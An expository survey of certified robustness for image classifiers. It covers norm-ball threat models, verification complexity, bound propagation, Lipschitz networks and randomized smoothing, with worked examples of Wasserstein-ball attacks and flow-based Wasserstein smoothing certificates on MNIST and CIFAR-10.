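# Robustness certificates beyond norm balls: Wasserstein, perceptual and generative-model perturbation sets

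## Threat models, perturbation sets and what a certificate proves

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks that score every class and return the one with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, traces the worry about such systems to two groups who independently found in the early 2010s that tiny deliberate changes to an input can flip the label. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and a person often cannot tell it from the original. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change in a specified set will alter the label of one particular input.

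A threat model specifies which changes an adversary, or nature, may make to an input. It assigns each input x a perturbation set S(x). *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) informally describes this set as the examples that count as equivalent to x. The usual choice is a norm ball, S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, where δ is the change and ε the radius. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes.

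An attacker searches S(x) for an input x′ that maximizes the loss of the classifier's output h(x′) against the true label y. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes small steps that raise the loss and moves back to the nearest point in S(x) whenever a step leaves the set.

An attack can disprove robustness by finding a counterexample, but it can't prove robustness, because it checks only a few thousand points of an infinite set. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight for which 200 attack steps with 10 random restarts found no error, while exhaustive search of the same set found an image that the network labels "two". Entire defenses have also failed under stronger attacks. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, note that this happened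 to many defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018, soon after the acceptances were announced.

A certificate proves that f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in S(x). As Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong at x can still have a valid certificate there. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a certificate of unlimited radius for every input, so *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

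### Why exact verification is hard

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a perturbation set and either proves stability or returns "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it proves every true one, given enough time.

A sound and complete verifier is easy to describe for networks built from ReLUs, the most common nonlinear unit. A ReLU computes max(0, v), so it either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing which units are on and which are off makes the network linear, and linear programming can then find the worst case for that pattern. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The paper's solver delays splitting into cases as long as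 possible, and it proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks with only ReLU activations. It also fills a gap in the earlier proof that the problem is in NP by bounding how many digits a counterexample needs.

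Strictly, NP-completeness applies to deciding whether a bad input exists. A certifier must decide the complement, whether all inputs are fine, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, accordingly lists the verification of interval properties for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. Wurm also cites a result by Soltanalian that, under standard assumptions, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time even on networks with random noise added to their weights. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easy to verify. Still, most certificates in use come from methods that give up completeness or replace certainty with a stated confidence.

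### Three routes to a certificate on a norm ball

A toy network illustrates two of the routes. It has two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score for class A is h₁, and the score for class B is h₂ + 0.3. At x = (0.6, 0.4) the scores are 1.0 and 0.5, so the predicted class is A with a margin of 0.5.

Bound propagation encloses the input set and propagates that enclosure through the network layer by layer. In its simplest form, which Gowal and colleagues studied, the enclosure is an interval for every unit. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and offsets b have interval midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval. In the toy network, if each input can move by up to 0.1, h₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and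 h₂ in [0, 0.4], so A scores at least 0.8 and B at most 0.7, and the answer cannot change. If each input can move by up to 0.15, the lower bound for A is 0.7 and the upper bound for B is 0.8, so the method no longer certifies the answer, although the true margin never falls below 0.2 in that set. The bounds are loose because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is small and h₂ is highest when x₁ is large, but separate intervals allow both at once. The method certifies the answer only for ε below 0.125, while the answer is stable up to 0.25.

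In a deep network this slack accumulates from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues found that putting the interval bound into the training loss can remove much of it, producing networks for which the bound is fairly tight. Each bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, they reached a certified accuracy of about 32% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which was then the best result. They used an exact solver for the final check where it could finish in time.

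A Lipschitz bound uses one number for the whole network, the Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest factor by which the network can stretch distances. A change of ℓ2 length ‖δ‖ therefore moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. That movement may lower the top score and raise the runner-up together, so the gap between them can shrink by up to √2 · L‖δ‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues thus certify every change shorter than margin / (√2 · L). The weights of the toy network stretch every vector by exactly √2 and a ReLU never increases distances, so L = √2 and the certified radius is 0.5 / (√2 · √2) = 0.25, which in this example is the exact distance to the nearest input labeled B.

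The Lipschitz constant L is harder to bound tightly for larger networks. The simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers, which assumes that every layer amplifies a change as much as it can on the same input. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that this product was about 40 times too large, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. To reduce this looseness, later work has built networks from layers whose constant is 1 by construction. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified 22.4% of test images at ℓ2 radius 1, with 41.0% accuracy on unperturbed images. A second model certified 41.2% at radius 36/255.

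Such certificates are deterministic, but they can be wrong if the code that computes them is flawed. A common algorithm for computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and inflates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal audit of one published certifier by Tobler and others. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but the auditors found more adversarial examples within that radius than would be possible if that percentage were correct.

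Gaussian smoothing, the main form of randomized smoothing, does not look inside the network at all. It starts from any base classifier f and defines a new classifier g: g(x) is the class that f returns most often when x receives random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every change of ℓ2 length below

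R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 raise it to 1.16.

The proof for two classes considers the worst case for f. Moving the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give class A a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that gives A the smallest share after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A real network may not resemble this worst case, but the vote counts cannot rule it out. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the theorem is tight, meaning that the largest set certifiable from the class probabilities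 alone is exactly an ℓ2 ball. A certificate for a differently shaped set therefore needs other noise, noise in some other space, or more knowledge of f.

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure guesses the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then draws 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. It uses one minus that bound as the upper bound on p_B. The certificate is probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius that is too large. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, the value the formula gives when all 100,000 copies are assigned to the guessed class. In 2019 one ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds, and certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel value across its full range,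 or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

Smoothing has improved since. In 2022, Carlini and others put a pretrained image-generating diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier to remove the noise before the vote. The denoised images differ somewhat from clean ones, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier on the worst of these differences. This gave the best ℓ2 certificates reported up to that time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Deterministic guarantees still mean lower certified accuracy. A Lipschitz network reached 22.4% at radius 1 in 2026, well below what smoothing achieved at that radius in 2019.

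### What norm balls leave out

All of these numbers describe balls in pixel space, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what people notice. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) applied small shifts, rotations and blurs to two test sets and measured the average change in both ℓ2 norm and Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one image into the other by moving pixel brightness.

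| Change | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% of the width | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
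| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

Hu and colleagues warn that the two scales measure different things, so only the growth within a column is very informative. (The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 values cannot be for pixels between 0 and 1, because two such images are at most 55.4 apart.) Moving a digit four times as far increases the Wasserstein distance about fourfold but only doubles the ℓ2 distance. The ℓ2 norm compares the images pixel by pixel, so once the strokes of the moved digit no longer overlap the old ones, moving it further adds little.

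In the first row of the table, a 5% shift moves a 28-pixel digit by less than one and a half pixels, but its ℓ2 size is 5.2, more than three times the radius of 1.58 in the audit above. Even if a ball large enough to contain this harmless shift could be certified, it would also let an adversary turn 27 pixels from black to white. That is enough to add a stroke two pixels wide and thirteen long to the original digit, which can turn it into a different digit.

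Some alternatives to norm balls replace pixel distance with Wasserstein distance or with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a network's internal activations. Others use a generator, a network that turns a short code into an image, and contain all the images it produces from a ball of codes. These sets limit the distance between codes rather than between images.

Perturbation sets differ in how easily an algorithm can search them. On an ℓ∞ ball, the projection step of an attack clips each pixel. On a more complicated set, finding the nearest allowed image may be an optimization problem of its own, and a weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

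Perturbation sets differ in how tightly a verifier can enclose them. Intervals describe an ℓ∞ ball of inputs exactly, although the network's layers can then add slack. The rotations of one image form a thin curve in pixel space, and the smallest box around that curve consists almost entirely of images that are not rotations. A certificate for the box would also hold for the curve, but the verifier will often fail to find one.

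Any mismatch between the perturbation set and the changes that matter is specification error, which a careful proof cannot repair. Using a better distance does not guarantee a match. When Hu and colleagues trained networks against Wasserstein attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with a 3-pixel blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%, but accuracy on MNIST digits shifted by 10% fell from 85.8% to 82.3%. If real pairs of original and altered images can be collected, Wong and Kolter propose testing directly whether the set around each original contains a point within a small distance of the altered image. This test can detect a set that leaves out real changes, but not one that includes too much. The set of all possible images passes with zero error, even though only constant classifiers have a certificate on it.

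## The Wasserstein ball around an image and how it is attacked

Computing the Wasserstein distance between two images starts with dividing each pixel value by its image's total, so that each image's values add up to 1. Each value is then that pixel's share of the brightness, usually called its mass.

A transport plan Π describes one way to turn image x into image z by moving mass. It is a table with a row and a column for every pixel, and its entry Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j. Row i must add up to xᵢ, because all the mass at pixel i has to end up somewhere, even if it stays in place. Column j must add up to zⱼ, and no entry may be negative. The cost matrix C holds the distance Cᵢⱼ between pixels i and j, counted in pixels. The cost of a plan, ⟨Π, C⟩, is the sum of Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ over all pairs of pixels. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

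W(x, z) = min ⟨Π, C⟩ over all plans Π that turn x into z.

In the 1-Wasserstein distance, moving mass twice as far adds twice as much to the total. The 2-Wasserstein distance uses squared distances. In color images, the attacks described here move mass within the red, green and blue channels but not between them.

### A four-pixel example

Take a row of four pixels with values 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. They add up to 2, so the masses are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Let the target have masses 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Pixel 1 has 0.2 too much and pixel 4 has 0.2 too little, and one of the cheapest plans sends that mass straight across:

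| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| from 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| from 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| from 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| total received | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Mass that stays in place adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance, so this plan gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. For pixels in a row, the distance equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two images' running totals. The running totals here are 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1, which differ by 0.2 three times, so no plan gives less than 0.6. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) use this formula in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* to attack classifiers of heart signals. Two-dimensional images have no such formula, so a program has to search for the plan with the smallest total of mass times distance.

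Other plans reach the same target at a higher cost. If every pixel spread its mass over the whole row in the target's proportions, the cost would be 1.08.

If pixel 1 had sent its 0.2 to pixel 2 instead of pixel 4, the Wasserstein distance would have been 0.2, a third as large. The ℓ2 distance between the two sets of masses is 0.28 in both cases.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x contains every image z with W(x, z) ≤ ε. With ε = 0.1, an adversary may move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 1% of it by ten. (The same distance can compare whole datasets, as in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), where the mass that moves is the probability of data points.)

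### Projected Sinkhorn, the 2019 attack

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed this ball as a threat model and attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent. Each iteration first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then raises or lowers every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The result, w, usually lies outside the ball.

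The next step is to find the image z in the ball that is closest to w:

minimize ½‖w − z‖² such that Π turns x into z and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ ε.

The program has to find an image and a transport plan together, and the plan for a 784-pixel MNIST digit has 614,656 entries.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter made the problem manageable by adding an entropy penalty, γ Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, which favors plans that spread mass widely. The idea came from Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, who used it to compute transport distances because exact solvers became too expensive beyond a few hundred pixels. With the penalty, the best plan always has the form

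Πᵢⱼ = aᵢ · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ) · bⱼ,

with one factor for each row, one for each column and a single price ψ on distance. That leaves 1,569 unknowns for an MNIST digit.

The standard Sinkhorn algorithm finds such factors when both images are known. As *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes, it rescales the rows to match one image, then the columns to match the other, and repeats. In the attack, z is unknown, so the modified version, projected Sinkhorn, cycles through three updates:

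1. Set each aᵢ so that row i adds up to xᵢ.
2. Set each bⱼ so that column j adds up to zⱼ, where zⱼ = wⱼ − γ log bⱼ. This equation has no elementary solution, and the program solves it numerically for every pixel.
3. Raise the price ψ if the plan costs more than ε, and lower it if the plan costs less.

The multiplier on transport distance controls how far mass spreads. In the four-pixel row with equal column factors, a multiplier of 1 gives pixel 1 the weights 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05 for distances of zero to three, so pixel 1 keeps 64% of its mass after the row update. With a multiplier of 3, it keeps 95%.

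A last shortcut lets mass move only within a small window around each pixel, usually 5 by 5. This local transport plan has 25 entries per pixel, or 19,600 for an MNIST digit. Every image it produces is still within the ball, but Hu and colleagues point out that it cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels.

The attack repeats the gradient step and the projection. Levine and Feizi (2019) report in *Wasserstein Smoothing* that it runs for 200 iterations, enlarges the ball every ten, and records the radius at which the label first changes. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 3% with this attack. They also used it for adversarial training, which trains a network to classify attacked images correctly.

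### Repairing the ball

Dividing an image by its total pixel value removes all information about its brightness. Hu and colleagues exploited this by dividing every MNIST test image by 30. The normalized masses stay the same, so the Wasserstein distance from the original is zero, yet the adversarially trained network from 2019 misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. A person would certainly notice the change, since a white pixel drops to about 8 out of 255. But the threat model as written allowed it, so a certificate for that ball would have had to cover it. The 2019 attack never produced these images because it rescaled its results to the original brightness.

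A second flaw was in the attack. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and the 2019 program enforced this by clamping, which set any value above 1 to 1. Clamping can push an image out of a Wasserstein ball, though never out of an ℓp ball, because it cannot increase the ℓp distance from the original. In the four-pixel row, moving all of pixel 3's brightness to pixel 2 gives the values 0.8, 1.2, 0 and 0. This image is on the edge of a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2. Clamping lowers 1.2 to 1, which removes some brightness and changes the masses to 0.44, 0.56, 0 and 0. The clamped image is 0.24 from the original, outside the ball.

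Hu and colleagues found that the 2019 attack rarely broke its limit this way, because its images often used less than half of the allowed distance. When they tried stronger attacks with the same clamping, the images exceeded the limit by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

Their corrected threat model, the constrained Wasserstein ball, adds two conditions:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1}.

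An image's ℓ1 norm is its total brightness, so dimming is no longer allowed. Adding the cap on pixel values to the projection made clamping unnecessary but increased the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes on one GPU. Starting each projection from the previous one's final factors reduced the time to 38 minutes.

### Stronger attacks

Hu and colleagues also changed the gradient step. Their attack changes each pixel in proportion to its effect on the loss, rather than changing every pixel by the same amount, and it takes much larger steps. They tested it on the adversarially trained networks from 2019 and found that most of the apparent robustness had come from the old attack's weak search. They stated radii as ε times the number of pixels, so on MNIST a scaled radius of 100 means ε ≈ 0.13, enough to move 13% of a digit's brightness by one pixel. At that scaled radius, the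 MNIST network's accuracy was 94% under the old attack, 88% with larger steps, and 39% with both changes. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 82%, 55% and 20%.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced much of the weakness to the projection. They generated two random 400-pixel images at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto balls around the other. For a ball of radius 0.5, the correct projection is at distance 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn returned images at distances between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the size of the entropy penalty. For a ball of radius 1, the image was already inside and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn pulled it in to a distance between 0.36 and 0.56. On MNIST digits with a limit of 0.5, the attacked images were on average only 0.11 from the originals.

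The four-pixel example suggests one reason. Spreading mass over the whole row had a transport cost of 1.08, but the resulting image was only 0.6 away from the original. The entropy penalty favors spreading, so the attack's transport cost includes movements in opposite directions that cancel out.

Wu and colleagues add that the entropy penalty can outweigh the squared distance that the projection is supposed to minimize. If an image has 784 equal pixels with a total mass of 1, changing each pixel by a tenth of its value alters the squared-distance term by about 0.000006. At γ = 1/1000, the setting used in 2019 for MNIST, spreading the mass evenly over 5-by-5 windows can improve the entropy term by about 0.003. A smaller γ helps, but it requires more iterations and eventually causes numerical overflow.

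Their own attacks search over transport plans directly and take the column totals as the perturbed image, so the allowed plans only have to satisfy the row totals and the distance limit. The first attack takes a gradient step on the plan, then finds the nearest allowed plan exactly. To do this, it sets a penalty on distance, solves each row separately with that penalty, and raises or lowers the penalty depending on whether the plan exceeds the limit. Each try halves the range of possible penalties, and about 15 tries were enough. Projected Sinkhorn needed between 33 and 116 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and each iteration took five to seven times as long as one of these tries.

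The second attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. The attack finds the allowed plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way toward it. Any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the search never leaves the ball. The attack still uses a small entropy penalty, only to pick out a stable solution. Its iterations were two to three times faster than those of the exact projection.

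Both attacks can produce pixel values above 1. On a sample of MNIST digits, the exact projection pushed one pixel above 4. Wu and colleagues therefore apply a separate correction that restores the pixel range without leaving the Wasserstein ball. The correction weakens the attack, raising accuracy under the exact-projection attack from 42.6% to 63.4% on MNIST at radius 0.1. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks after this correction, except in the projected Sinkhorn column, which has no correction and uses the smallest penalty that ran without numerical failure. These choices, if anything, favor the older attack.

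| Test set and radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet (100 images), 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

A radius of 0.005 lets the adversary move half a percent of the brightness by one pixel.

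The exact attack also changed what Wasserstein perturbations look like. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image, which made them seem more natural than pixel noise. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy penalty, which makes every pixel spread its mass to its neighbors. The flows cancel in flat regions, but at edges brightness moves from the light side to the dark side and traces the outline. With little or no penalty, the perturbations affected only a few pixels. Wu and colleagues reproduced the outlines by raising the penalty.

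### What adversarial training achieved

Under the exact attack at radius 0.1, the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2019 kept an accuracy of 1.1%, while an ordinary network kept 63.4%. Training against the weaker projected Sinkhorn attack had made the network easier to fool, although its accuracy under that attack was 95.0%. If both groups attacked the same released network, as their descriptions suggest, then even the 39% that Hu and colleagues measured at the slightly larger radius of 0.13 was far too high an estimate of its robust accuracy.

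Training against stronger attacks made networks more robust. An MNIST network that Wu and colleagues trained against Frank–Wolfe attacks kept 59.7% accuracy at radius 0.5 under their strongest attack, compared with 0.6% for the 2019 network. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.8%. None of these figures is a guarantee, and the certified radii of the time were much smaller. Levine and Feizi reached a median certified radius of 0.013 on MNIST.

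Some results also suggest that the attacks still miss adversarial examples. Against the 2019 MNIST network, accuracy under the corrected Frank–Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at radius 0.5. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to the correction of pixel values. The CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained with their own attack kept 43% accuracy at every scaled radius they tested from 200 to 1,600. An adversary should have many more options at eight times the radius, so the constant accuracy may reflect a limit of the search.

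### Shifts, rotations and blurs

Hu and colleagues also tested their adversarially trained networks on the shifts, rotations and blurs whose distances they had measured. The table gives the full percent accuracy results for these networks and for ordinary ones.

| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
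| Shift by 5% of the width | 97.8 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 93.1 | 75.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

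Hu and colleagues count only the results for blurs on CIFAR-10 as a success, though the result for the 20° rotation on that dataset also improved, by 6.5 points. The trained network did worse almost everywhere else, partly because training had lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 6 to 10 points.

Their main explanation is that training protects too small a ball. At a radius of about 1.0, the distance of a 5% shift on MNIST, their trained network kept only 14% accuracy under attack, so its robustness did not extend to the distances of real shifts. The 5-by-5 windows are a further limit, because they restrict training to two-pixel movements, while a 20% shift on MNIST is more than five pixels.

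Distance is only part of the explanation. The 3-pixel blur on MNIST is the smallest change in the test, at an average distance of 0.3, yet training still lowered accuracy on it by more than 10 points. The ordinary network already classified 98.6% of those images correctly, which left almost no room for improvement, whereas it misclassified most of the blurred CIFAR-10 images.

Hu and colleagues note that training on examples of likely changes is an effective defense when those changes are known in advance. A Wasserstein ball can be defined without knowing them, but it contains a vast number of irregular movements that no camera would produce. Hu and colleagues suggest restricting the ball to smooth movements, for example by limiting how much the direction and length of movement vary across the image. This variation is zero in a pure shift, where all the brightness moves the same distance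 in the same direction. The restriction is not convex, so it does not fit easily into the projection methods that make these attacks practical.

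## Certifying Wasserstein balls by adding noise to pixel flows

Levine and Feizi proposed the first certificate for a Wasserstein ball in October 2019, eight months after the projected Sinkhorn attack appeared. Their method, Wasserstein smoothing, is a form of randomized smoothing that adds noise to the movement of brightness between neighboring pixels instead of to the pixel values. The Wasserstein distance becomes an ℓ1 norm when written in terms of these movements, and researchers already knew how to certify ℓ1 balls.

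### Flows along a row of pixels

A row of n pixels has n − 1 borders between neighbors. Let Fᵢ be the net mass that crosses border i from left to right, with a negative value for movement to the left. If x turns into x′, the mass that crossed border i is the mass that used to lie to its left minus the mass that lies there now:

Fᵢ = (x₁ + … + xᵢ) − (x′₁ + … + x′ᵢ).

Two images therefore determine exactly one flow F. Its entries are the differences between the images' running totals. The absolute values of these differences add up to the 1-Wasserstein distance, so that distance is the ℓ1 norm ‖F‖₁.

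In the four-pixel row, x has masses 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and x′ has 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The flow across each of the three borders is 0.2, so the total flow is 0.6, which equals the distance found earlier.

Flows can also serve as coordinates if we fix a reference image with all its mass in pixel 1 and describe every other image by the flow that produces it from the reference. The coordinates of x are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and those of x′ are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. They differ by 0.2 in each position, so the ℓ1 distance between them is again 0.6. A different reference would shift both sets of coordinates equally, so their difference would not change.

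### Flows on a grid

A 28-by-28 MNIST digit has 1,512 borders between horizontal or vertical neighbors, far fewer than the 614,656 entries of its transport plan. Applying a flow F produces the image x + MF, where the matrix M subtracts each flow from the pixel it leaves and adds it to the pixel it enters. Building on a 2007 result by Ling and Okada, Levine and Feizi proved the flow lemma:

W(x, x′) = min ‖F‖₁ over all flows F with x + MF = x′.

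The lemma holds when the distance between two pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. Any longer movement then splits into single steps with the same total transport cost. The 2-Wasserstein distance lacks this property, because moving mass two pixels costs four units but moving it one pixel twice costs two.

The minimum is necessary because a grid allows many flows between the same two images. For example, sending 0.1 of the mass in a circle around the four pixels of a 2-by-2 block leaves the image unchanged, but the flow has an ℓ1 norm of 0.4.

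Flows are additive, so applying F and then G gives x + MF + MG, the same image as applying F + G once. A perturbation at Wasserstein distance ρ thus shifts an image's flow coordinates by some flow of ℓ1 norm ρ, whichever of the image's many possible coordinates the proof starts from. Adding random flows to the image has the same effect as adding random numbers to its coordinates. A smoothing certificate for an ℓ1 ball of flows therefore carries over to a Wasserstein ball of images.

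Only the proof uses the reference image. The program draws one random number per border, moves that much mass across it, and passes the result to the classifier, without having to solve a transport problem.

### From the vote to a radius

The noise on each border follows a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, whose density is proportional to exp(−√2|t|/σ). Shifting the center of the noise by a flow of norm ρ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ). The score of a class is the probability that the base classifier returns it under this noise, so every score also changes by at most that factor. In the worst case the winning score p_A shrinks by the full factor while the runner-up's score p_B grows by it. The answer is safe if

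p_A ≥ e^(2√2ρ/σ) · p_B.

Lecuyer and others had derived this ℓ1 condition in 2019 from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published statistic.

The 2019 attack measures straight-line distances between pixels, which are shorter than distances in steps. A diagonal neighbor is two steps away but only 1.41 pixels away in a straight line. Since the ratio never exceeds √2, certifying a straight-line radius R requires a step radius of √2R. Levine and Feizi make this substitution and replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. Solving for the radius gives

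R = σ/4 · ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)).

With σ = 0.01 and a score of 0.99, the logarithm is 4.60 and R is 0.0115. An adversary with that budget can move 1.15% of the image's brightness by one pixel.

Levine and Feizi estimate the score with the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, using 1,000 noisy copies to guess the class and 10,000 to compute a lower bound on its score at 95% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is only 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9997, because a class with that true score would be predicted for every copy 5% of the time. The largest radius that these samples can certify at σ = 0.01 is therefore 0.0203.

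### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi compared their method with a simpler one that adds Laplace noise to the pixel values. Mass that moves leaves one pixel and enters another at least one pixel away, so ‖x − x′‖₁ is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. An ℓ1 certificate of radius 2R thus implies a Wasserstein certificate of radius R. At the same noise level and the same score, the Wasserstein radius from the simpler method is smaller than theirs by a factor of √2.

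The table shows their MNIST results. Wrongly classified digits count as uncertified in the median radius. "Base" is the accuracy of the base classifier on single noisy copies.

| σ | Flow noise: accuracy | Flow noise: base | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy | Pixel noise: base | Pixel noise: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 0.0062 |
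| 0.01 | 98.0% | 95.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 89.3% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 79.7% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 67.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 43.7% | 0 | 61.4% | 33.8% | 0 |

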